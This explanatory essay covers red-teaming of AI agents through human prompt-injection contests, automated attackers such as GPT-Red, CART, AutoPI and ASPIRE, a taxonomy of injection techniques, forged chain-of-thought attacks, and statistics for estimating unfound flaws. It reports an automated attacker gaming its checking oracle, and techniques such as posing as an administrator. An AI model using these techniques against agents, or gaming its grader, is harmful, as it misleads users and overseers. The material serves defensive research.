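Under these rules, entrants benefit from finding one template that works and using it everywhere. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, an entrant could score up to 968 times, but a second technique against the same model in the same scenario added nothing on the leaderboard. However, success is much easier to judge than novelty. A copied template also will not break every model, so entrants who want the last few points may have to invent something new.

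Organisers have tried to reward other qualities. Microsoft's email contest gave extra points for levels that few teams had solved. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten forbidden questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. The larger prize for a single prompt encourages people to look for a general weakness, which is more likely to point to an underlying cause than ten separate tricks are.

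To reward novelty directly, someone has to define it. In a small contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, judges awarded four $250 prizes. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* says one was for an attack that the judges would never have thought of. People can recognize an unfamiliar idea, but their judgements are slow and subjective, and the $1,000 total is a small incentive compared with what Gray Swan paid for successful attacks.

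Automated scoring can measure novelty at scale, but entrants can learn to exploit it. *AI Agent Security (Part 1)*, a participant's account of a 2026 contest hosted by OpenAI, Google and IEEE, describes one such scoring rule. A successful attack earned up to 16 points, depending on its severity, and 2 more for each distinct pattern of agent behaviour. Stealing the same data by the same method counted as a distinct pattern if the agent sent the data to a different web domain, so an entrant could collect the bonus repeatedly by changing the domain.

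The contests varied in too many other ways to show which prizes produce more new techniques. Work on automated attackers gives some indirect support for paying for new techniques. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that a larger collection of successful attacks was mostly rewordings. A contest could reward new techniques by paying a large bonus for the first success with each one and having people settle disputes about what counts as new.

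### Rounds held in 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios came out each week until 2 November.

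Entrants in this contest attacked production agent harnesses, the software that companies put around their models. This removes one limit of the 2025 Arena, because entrants could exploit mistakes in how a real product handles a model's output, as well as the model's willingness to follow instructions.

It also makes the contest harder to enter. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. In response, Gray Swan has added training and beginners' challenges. Fredrikson thinks a student without a technical background can still become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is wrong, contests will lose people like the Melbourne lawyer, and the remaining entrants will have backgrounds closer to those of the companies'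 own testers.

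## Automated red-teaming of AI systems

A public contest lasts a few weeks, but the company behind the email agent may change its model at any time. An automated attacker can test each new version as soon as it exists. The attacker is usually another language model, because the attacks consist of text that has to fit its surroundings. The best attackers can now break more test scenarios than people do. It is less clear whether they find new kinds of attack, partly because an attacker rewarded for success tends to repeat whatever worked.

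### An attacker that revises its attempts

The simplest design is an ordinary language model instructed to attack. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Microsoft in which a Challenger writes the tests, a Target responds to them, and a Judge decides whether each response was a failure.

The program starts each round by looking up the results so far for each category of risk. It chooses a category and an attack strategy, favouring categories that have produced failures but also returning to those it has barely tested. If it has a known test case of that type, it passes the case to the Challenger along with recent results. The Challenger writes a new test, and the Target answers it or acts on it with mock tools. The Judge records whether the Target failed, how serious the failure was and what to try next, and the program saves this record for the next round.

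Suppose the email agent ignores an instruction in a stranger's email and mentions that it looked like spam. The Judge records this, and the Challenger's next test might put the same instruction in a meeting invitation. The models don't change between rounds.

Revising does help. In OpenAI's test, a prompted model attacking a defending model succeeded more often when it saw each result before writing its next attempt than when it made the same number of separate attempts. Zhang and colleagues also found more failures with CART than by replaying fixed tests, on every target where they could compare the two. But CART directs much of its testing at weak spots, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. The results also depended on which models served as Challenger and Judge, and a model that wrote effective tests was not always a reliable Judge.

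### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards a model for good results and adjusts it so that the behaviour behind them becomes more likely. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-Red, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. A round goes roughly like this:

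1. The program picks a task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks one place where GPT-Red may write, such as a single search result, and a harmful goal, such as leaking a simulated password.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what the defender did and revises the attack. It can repeat this within a limited budget.
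4. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject it if it changes anything a real attacker couldn't reach.
5. The defender meets the final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.
6. The program adjusts both models according to their rewards.

As the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find another. In smaller trial runs, OpenAI saw the attacker's success rate dip each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recover as the attacker switched to another.

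The attacker also learns to exploit the oracle. In one test, the defender was told not to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The oracle, in this case a checking program, counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a failure. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. These failures reveal mistakes in the test rather than in the model, and somebody has to separate them from the model's real failures.

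### A search that works through a list

Neither design guarantees variety, but a researcher can get it by giving the attacker a list of techniques and making it try every one. In *SoK* (2026), Damianakis and Psounis provide such a list, called PIAtlas. They considered an attacker with a fixed request, such as having an email assistant send meeting notes to an outsider, and identified six other things in the text that the attacker could change.

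| What the attacker changes | Name in PIAtlas | Techniques | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | 7 | Cancelling earlier instructions, adding a step to the task |
| The apparent source | Structural spoofing | 5 | Fake tool results, fake conversation turns |
| How easily a check can read the text | Obfuscation | 8 | Encoding, switching language |
| The reason to comply | Social engineering | 7 | Claims of authority, urgency |
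| The situation | Scenario framing | 4 | Role-play, fiction |
| The form of the reply | Output coercion | 3 | Forcing a format, forbidding refusal |

The 34 techniques divide into 131 sub-techniques. The six groups, which Damianakis and Psounis call classes, share one underlying cause, so they are better described as groups of techniques within a single vulnerability class, prompt injection.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents an attacker built around this list. AutoPI first tries a stock attack. If that fails, a language model writes a short attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques in this version of the list. If those fail too, the model rewrites each one up to three times, using a judging model's explanation of what went wrong but keeping to the same sub-technique. AutoPI therefore makes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario. To save money, it stops at its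 first success and moves on to the next scenario.

### GPT-Red and the human competitors

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a replica of Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, compared with 13% for attacks by people. Both sets of attacks targeted GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

The 13% human result is probably an average over individual attacks, not the share of scenarios that people broke at least once. In the original contest, people broke 35% of scenarios at least once even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. OpenAI's paper also describes the human result as an average success rate. It reports that GPT-5.5 roughly matched that rate with a single attack per scenario and no practice, while GPT-Red reached 84% after practising on the defender.

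People could also practise by trying an attack repeatedly before submitting it to the contest. But GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave and received fewer attempts than any other model, according to Dziemian and colleagues. The text of OpenAI's paper describes GPT-Red's budget only as a limited number of queries, so the effort on the two sides can't be compared. GPT-Red may also have had better feedback, because in training it often received the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, which contest entrants did not receive.

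OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.5 better separates the effects of practice and training. Letting GPT-5.5 practise on the defender raised its success rate significantly, so part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from practice, which also helps a model without GPT-Red's training. With the same number of practice queries, GPT-Red still did better than GPT-5.5. In a separate test of ten data-theft tasks, the two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

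GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by posing as a trusted administrator, an old trick. OpenAI notes that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

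### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Most defences with near-zero reported failure rates against fixed sets of attacks failed once attackers adapted to the defences. To find out how robust its agent is, a company therefore has to test it with an attacker that can see the results and try again.

The measured failure rate of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, depends heavily on the test. None of the human attacks from the late-2025 contest worked on it, and OpenAI found that the one recorded success was a grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, slightly under 4% succeeded. OpenAI had kept the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, and some whole types of task, out of the training. On these harder tests, attacks succeeded less than half the time, and 11% of the time on the test where GPT-5.6 did best. For GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, OpenAI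 reports a failure rate of 0.05%.

Except for the result on human attacks, these figures all involve a single attacker, GPT-Red, which also supplied the training data. An attacker that uses different methods might do better or worse against GPT-5.6.

### Fake chain-of-thought attacks

Reasoning models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In a fake chain-of-thought attack, the attacker's text imitates those notes, so the model may treat the attacker's plan as its own. In OpenAI's main example, GPT-Red planted such notes in a search result, and the defending model ran a command that sent out simulated user data.

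In its July announcement, OpenAI called this a novel class of direct prompt injection and said an early version of GPT-Red had found it. In a footnote to the paper, OpenAI more cautiously calls the attack "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and credits concurrent work. That work, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), came out in March and calls the attack CoT Forgery.

People were already using the technique in late 2025. In that year's contest, Dziemian and colleagues counted 13,878 attempts that planted fake reasoning, and this strategy had the highest success rate of the 27 they listed. Martin Kuo and colleagues had published a closely related technique, H-CoT, in February 2025, 17 months before OpenAI's announcement. In H-CoT, a user's message imitates a model's intermediate reasoning to get past its safety checks.

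OpenAI hasn't said when GPT-Red discovered the attack. The company had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, so the discovery could also date from around the end of 2025. GPT-Red may well have found the attack without human examples, since the attack appeared only late in training, after simpler ones. But the contest's organisers shared successful attacks with the companies whose models they tested, including OpenAI, so outsiders can't rule out some human influence.

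One reason to treat GPT-Red's fake reasoning as a new class of attack is that it succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, despite that model's training in ranking instructions by their source. When a known defence fails this often, the attack may have a separate cause that the defence doesn't address. However, further training of the same general kind, with new examples, cut the success rate to about 4% in GPT-5.6, as one would expect if the attack were a new technique within a known class.

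*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* gives a more direct reason to call forged reasoning a technique. It measured how strongly a model's internal activity marked a piece of text as the model's own reasoning. Genuine reasoning averaged 75%, a harmful request from the user scored close to zero, and forged reasoning scored 64% even though it arrived in the user's message. Across 626 attempts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest-scoring group. The model seems to identify the source of text partly by its style, which would also explain why fake system messages work. Damianakis and Psounis accordingly classify forged reasoning as structural spoofing, along with other fake conversation turns.

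GPT-Red's larger contribution may have been to strengthen the technique. Contest attempts using the technique succeeded 4.3% of the time, while OpenAI reports a 95% success rate for a version of GPT-Red that specialised in it. The tests differ too much to compare these rates directly. For example, most models in the contest had reasoning switched off, and entrants also had to hide the attack from the user.

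The technique still works on some models. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (November 2026) reports success rates of up to 50% in a simulated computer network when the attacker's text copied the style of the target's reasoning. The same orders never succeeded when written in a user's voice. How well the imitation worked depended heavily on the model.

### A new class in the Atlas browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser OpenAI launched in October 2025, has an agent that can click, type and send messages for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) reports that an automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection attacks against the agent. OpenAI responded by training a new model and strengthening the safeguards around it.

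OpenAI had trained this attacker with reinforcement learning too. The attacker tested each draft in a simulator that showed how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and then revised the draft. This gave it an advantage over outsiders, who can't see that reasoning. According to the company, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, and some led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

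This is evidence that automated search can find something people had missed in a product already in public use. But OpenAI didn't describe the new class, so outsiders can't check whether its cause was new, and the same is true of Microsoft's "Ginger" and "Photon". The one example OpenAI published is ordinary indirect prompt injection, in which an email makes the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when it is supposed to be writing an out-of-office reply.

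The unnamed class might be fake chain-of-thought attacks, which an early version of GPT-Red could have found around the same time. OpenAI's two announcements may therefore describe the same technique rather than two new classes.

### Why attackers narrow their search

Suppose an attacker has two techniques against the email agent. Posing as the IT department works in 40% of attempts, and writing in another language works in 10%. The attacker starts by using them equally, and after each round it divides its next attempts in proportion to each technique's successes. After one round it poses as the IT department 80% of the time, after two rounds 94%, and after four rounds more than 99%. Real training is more complicated, but it also pushes the attacker toward the technique that succeeds more often. A technique that needs several improvements before its first success earns no reward until then,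 so it may disappear even sooner.

When OpenAI trained attackers against a single defender, they often ended up with a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack beat them all. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that GPT-Red wrote for one defender often failed on others, which suggests it was adapting to each.

Narrow attacks also make poor training data. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which researchers trained a model on automated attacks that clustered around two templates. The training apparently left the model slightly more vulnerable to a family of attacks it had not seen in training, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

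Even a general attacker with many attempts can miss much of what a known technique can do. In a Google DeepMind test that Damianakis and Psounis also cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique. When the attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing, it withstood them in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't do so enough.

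The obvious remedy is to reward variety. Google DeepMind rewards its automated attacker for new ways of manipulating a model rather than for new wordings. An attacker rewarded on a simple measure of variety can exploit it with superficial changes, such as changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words at the start.

### Exploring and exploiting

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of attacking an AI agent between two language models. The Explore model looks for attacks on parts of the agent that it has hardly tested, and the Exploit model repairs, repeats and extends promising attacks. Both use a map of how outside text might travel through the agent, for example from a calendar entry to an outgoing email. ASPIRE updates the map after every test to show which routes have worked, which are blocked and which are untested.

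| Version of ASPIRE | Unique vulnerabilities | Tests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 45.5% |
| Explore only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Both | 96 | 52.4% |

On its own, the Exploit model had a higher success rate than the combined version but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities, partly because it was limited by design to ideas from an initial look at the agent. The combined version may also have run more tests, because each model could propose up to eight per round.

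ASPIRE counts a vulnerability as unique if it is a new combination of harmful result, method and entry point. If the same false claim gets the email agent to delete a file when placed in an email and again when placed in a calendar entry, that counts as two vulnerabilities. ASPIRE found some entry points that a tester could easily overlook, such as the title of an empty chat channel. A defender would want to know about these, but attacks through them are still indirect prompt injection.

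Three other attackers succeeded in less than 1% of tests with the same setups. The comparison is not quite fair, because ASPIRE could choose the harmful result and write both the user's harmless request and the attack, while the others had to work with fixed requests.

Counting vulnerabilities can also change which defence looks best. Of three defences tested against ASPIRE, PI-Guard lowered the success rate the most, but MELON eliminated 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. None of the three reduced the number of methods that worked at least once.

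### Coverage and success in AutoPI

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other automated attackers on AgentDojo, a set of 949 scenarios in which an agent handles banking, travel, messages and office work. The main test targeted Qwen3.6-35B, a model anyone can download. They measured technique coverage, the share of the 34 listed techniques that succeeded at least once.

| Attacker | Preparation before the test | Techniques that worked | Scenarios broken |
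|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | Reinforcement learning | 21 | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the stock attack only | None | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | Collecting successful strategies | 22 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, full list | None | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoDojo | None | 21 | 62.2% of an easier subset |

AutoPI covered the most techniques when it worked through the full list, but it broke only about half as many scenarios as Climbing the Hill. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. The trade-off between the variety of techniques and the number of scenarios broken is especially clear in the two versions of AutoPI, because they use the same models. The version that repeatedly rewrote one good attack broke more scenarios than the version that worked through the list, but almost all of its successes kept a technique from the original attack.

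AutoPI's lead of 31 techniques to 22 comes partly from how the techniques were counted. The comparison of the share of scenarios broken used equal amounts of computation, but the technique counts came from longer runs with different numbers of successes. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. AutoPI also searches using the same list of techniques that is used to score it. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the list, PIMiner equalled or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios, although AutoPI led on those that the stock attack had failed to break.

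AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios against the much more robust Claude Haiku 5.5, and the next-best methods broke 5. AutoPI covered nine techniques and Climbing the Hill covered seven, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance.

An attacker that breaks the most scenarios is useful for showing that an agent isn't safe to release. If the company already knows that and wants varied examples for training, AutoPI's broader set is probably more useful, but Damianakis and Psounis haven't yet tested this by training a model on it.

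### What a list leaves out

The three techniques that AutoPI's full search missed each worked for at least one of its rivals, so together the attackers succeeded with all 34 techniques on the list. Further testing of Qwen3.6-35B can't raise that score, but someone might still find a technique that isn't on the list.

Coverage is the fraction of listed techniques that worked, so unlisted techniques don't affect the score, however many exist. A successful attack of an unlisted kind might not stand out, because the labelling model can only assign labels from the list. It would either give the attack the nearest label or leave it unlabelled.

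A technique can also count as covered when an important version of it hasn't been tested. PIAtlas groups forged reasoning with other fake conversation turns, so an attacker that succeeded with any fake turn would get credit for the technique, even if it had never imitated a model's reasoning. A team using this list before reasoning models existed could have reported full coverage and then missed the most successful strategy of the late-2025 contest.

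Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh group. This shows that PIAtlas organises known attacks well, but the earlier schemes describe known attacks too, so the comparison can't rule out a seventh group. PIAtlas also leaves out how the text reaches the model and what the attacker wants, so a new entry point doesn't increase coverage.

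Their rules require a new group to appear in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. This keeps short-lived trends off the list, but it also means that a real discovery can't be added immediately.

GPT-Red has no such list and can write anything, so it could find an unlisted technique. But OpenAI's program sets the goal and the place where GPT-Red writes, and rewards it only for reaching that goal. As in the public contest, an attack that did a different kind of harm would count as a failure, so GPT-Red would learn to avoid it.

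## Estimating what has not been found

When an automated attacker stops breaking the email agent, the company can use statistics to estimate what more tests of the same kind would find. Most of these methods come from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in a forest after surveying part of it. The methods work well for known kinds of failure under steady conditions, but much less well for attacks that nobody has thought of.

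### When every test passes

Suppose the agent fails on an unknown share *p* of emails, and testers send it *n* emails chosen independently. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of passing every test satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

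After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, and an agent that failed at that rate would fail 1,000 times in a million emails. The company would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in a million. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but 3,000 tests can't show that.

It is easy to write tests that aren't independent. If the 3,000 tests are 30 emails reworded 100 times each, and all the rewordings of an email pass or fail together, the company has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. The rule also assumes that the oracle catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles.

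### Techniques seen once or twice

Suppose testers now attack the agent 10,000 times. Most attempts fail, but the successful ones use 40 different techniques. Of these, 12 worked exactly once and 6 exactly twice. The testers want to know the discovery probability, which here is the chance that the next attempt succeeds with a technique they haven't seen work.

They can estimate the discovery probability by setting aside one of the 10,000 attempts at random and checking whether its technique also succeeded in the other 9,999. The set-aside attempt is a discovery only if it is one of the 12 whose technique worked once, so the discovery probability is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. In general, the estimate is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of attempts. It is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good.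 The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to work on the Enigma cipher machine and shows how to use it on fuzzing runs that have found no vulnerability.

A second formula estimates how many techniques remain. If each attempt reveals a rare technique with probability *p*, the technique succeeds λ = *np* times on average. The chances of seeing it zero, one and two times are about e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. The first of these equals the square of the second divided by twice the third. If all the rare techniques are equally rare, the number not yet seen is therefore about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If some are rarer than others, the expected number is higher. This gives the Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, that the total number of kinds is at least about

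*S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number already seen. For the email agent, that is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, so at least 12 techniques are still missing.

The two results are consistent. Twelve missing techniques with a combined probability of 0.12% would each succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, another 10,000 attempts would reveal seven or eight of them. In a million attempts, each of the 12 would succeed about 100 times.

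This estimate is quite uncertain. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound of 1/*n* on the mean squared error of Good-Turing, whatever the mix of kinds. For 10,000 attempts, the bound allows a typical error of up to one percentage point, which is eight times the estimate. The error is usually much smaller when few kinds have appeared only once. A standard approximation, √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, gives an error of 0.05 percentage points here, so a fair range for the discovery probability is 0.02% to 0.22%.

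Chao1 has no such upper limit. There could be ten thousand further techniques that each work once in ten billion attempts, and the testers' results would look the same. For this reason, Chao argued that researchers should report a minimum rather than a best guess.

### Two teams and one total

A company with two teams can also estimate the total, including what neither team found, from how much their findings overlap. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. To estimate a fish population, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

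Say one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's flaws. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team's 20 are about two-thirds of the total, so there are about 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain to be found. In general, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*, where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of flaws on both.

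In Tuma and colleagues' study of two automotive companies, the two teams at the truck maker found 12 and 13 correct threats, with 6 in common. This gives an estimated total of 26, which is 7 more than the teams found together. At the company developing autonomous driving, lists of 32 and 40 with 14 in common give an estimate of about 91, which is 33 more than the teams found. These estimates may be too high because one team at each company used a method that skips low-priority threats, which reduces the overlap.

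The opposite error, an estimate that is too low, is at least as common. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so both teams find the easy ones. Their findings then overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimated total.

The formula fails when two methods look for different things. In the medical-records program that Elder and colleagues tested, the static tools found 823 flaws, the other three techniques found 211, and one flaw was on both lists. From those counts, capture-recapture estimates a total of 173,653 flaws, and one more shared flaw would have halved that estimate. A company can avoid this by having both teams use the same method, but the estimate will then leave out any flaws that method can't find.

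### How far ahead the counts can reach

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes this exchange and gives the answer as others refined it after Fisher: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which comes to 75.

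For additional effort equal to *t* times the original, the estimate multiplies each count by a power of *t*, giving *f*₁*t* − *f*₂*t*² + *f*₃*t*³ − …. This works up to *t* = 1, which doubles the sample. Beyond that, the powers of *t* grow so fast that the estimate becomes unreliable. Corbet had caught six species 15 times each, and for four more years of trapping (*t* = 2) the term for those species alone adds 6 × 2¹⁵, or nearly 200,000 species.

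Orlitsky and colleagues gave the later terms less weight. They proved that the improved method can predict the number of new kinds in a further sample up to roughly log *n* times as large as the original, where *n* is the size of the original, and that no method can do better for every possible mix of kinds. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, and increasing the sample to 100 million only doubles it. So if the company tests 10,000 emails and its customers then receive a billion, 100,000 times as many, no method can guarantee a useful forecast of how many new kinds of failure will appear.

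This is a worst case, and real programs or agents may be more regular. But a company that wants to rely on such regularity has to show that it exists.

### Fuzzing as a survey of species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing. Each input is treated as one animal caught, and its species is the path the input takes through the program, together with whether it crashes. A fuzzer that has found no crashes has still exercised thousands of paths, which provide plenty of data. Any new crash is also a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new crash.

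Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL itself reported only the time since it last found a new path, which can change by a factor of 10,000 within minutes. The estimates are much steadier. A tester using them would have continued after 12 hours and probably stopped after 24. The rest of the week raised the share of paths found by only about two percentage points, and the fuzzer never found a crash.

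For the crash-free first day, the rule of three puts the chance of a crash below 2.4 in 100 million, about 30 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. The Good-Turing figure is safer here because the rule of three assumes the chance is fixed, while a coverage-guided fuzzer builds on every new path it finds, so its chance of causing a crash can rise during the run.

In the main test, Böhme fuzzed six programs ten times each, for a total of 8.2 months of machine time. After 12 hours, the estimated number of paths was on average within 10% of the reference value for four programs. The other two took 48 hours to get that close. In the first minute, the estimates were far off, and for one program they were about seven times too high. Separate runs on the same program gave similar discovery probabilities, which suggests that a tester can learn something from a single run.

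However, nobody knows how many paths the programs really have, so the reference value was the same formula's estimate after 100 hours. The test therefore shows that the estimates settle down, but not that they are right. For libxml2, the counts after 48 hours implied about 9,900 paths. Böhme kept fuzzing it for 800 hours and found 10,846 on average, with no sign of levelling off. One run on libjpeg-turbo seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to 2,500 after 65 hours.

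### Errors in opposite directions

Good-Turing assumes that the search stays the same, but a coverage-guided fuzzer gets better at reaching new code as it runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias and finds that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below an agreed limit might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. The paper also proposes estimators that account for the bias.

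*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the estimate can also be too high. When the items counted are pieces of code, a single input can reach hundreds of new pieces at once. In the paper's example, the hundredth input enters a rarely visited part of a program, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimated probability of 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1.

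Their remedy is to count the inputs that contain at least one piece seen only once. The illustration has three such inputs, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth, and the time a tester would waste by stopping too late fell to a seventh.

The same correction matters for attacks on AI agents, because attempts in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used four strategies on average. If the 12 techniques that worked once on the email agent all came from four attempts, the chance of a discovery on the next attempt would be about 0.04%, a third of the original estimate.

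Lee and Böhme's correction doesn't help estimate the total number of things left to find. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which took more than a century of processor time. Coverage kept rising in 31 of the 32 programs when the researchers plotted time on a logarithmic scale, with each step ten times as long as the last, even though coverage always seems to level off on an ordinary time axis. This fits the exponential growth in the computing effort that fuzzing needs to make new discoveries. Where the true maximum was unknown, all seven estimators tested predicted a maximum that the fuzzers then passed.

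Researchers have proposed that adaptive bias has faded when the number of items seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The email agent's testers haven't reached that point, with 12 items seen once and 6 seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this proposal by comparing fuzzers with and without coverage feedback. Some of the tests will use artificial programs whose reachable code is known exactly, an idea from *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025). Both papers are registered reports, published before the results. Until such results are available, a company has more reason to trust an estimate of the next discovery than an estimate of the total.

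### Curves fitted to past discoveries

Another approach is to plot the number of vulnerabilities reported in a product against time, fit a curve and extend it. Researchers call these curves vulnerability discovery models. Some rise towards a ceiling, which represents the total number of vulnerabilities in the product.

*Empirical Methods for Evaluating Vulnerability Models* (Nguyen, 2014) tested eight of these models on 30 releases of Chrome, Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari. Refitting the models as months passed and counting vulnerabilities in several ways produced 31,241 curves. Only 36% fitted the data well, 44% did not fit, and the rest were inconclusive.

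It is also easier to fit past data than to forecast. A straight line predicted best in a browser's first year, and S-shaped curves did better from the second year. No model predicted adequately 24 months ahead, and none fitted well once a browser was more than about three years old.

For a new product, the most accurate model is a straight line, which has no upper limit and so gives no estimate of the total number of flaws or how many remain. The data also had errors. Nguyen found that the US vulnerability database attributed many flaws to old browser versions that didn't contain the faulty code.

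### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

If a language model refuses a harmful request in every test, the results give very little information for the rule of three or Good-Turing to use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. The same prompt can produce a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer once, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. The paper then predicts the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts.

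The researchers found that the highest success probability rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst of 10 prompts succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 100 with probability 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 1,000 prompts succeeds 1% of the time, the worst of 10,000 succeeds 10%, and the worst of 100,000 about 32%. To make a real forecast, the researchers fit this kind of relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

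Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts instead of extrapolating from the most extreme ones, was too low 72% of the time.

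Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, because reading that from the model takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

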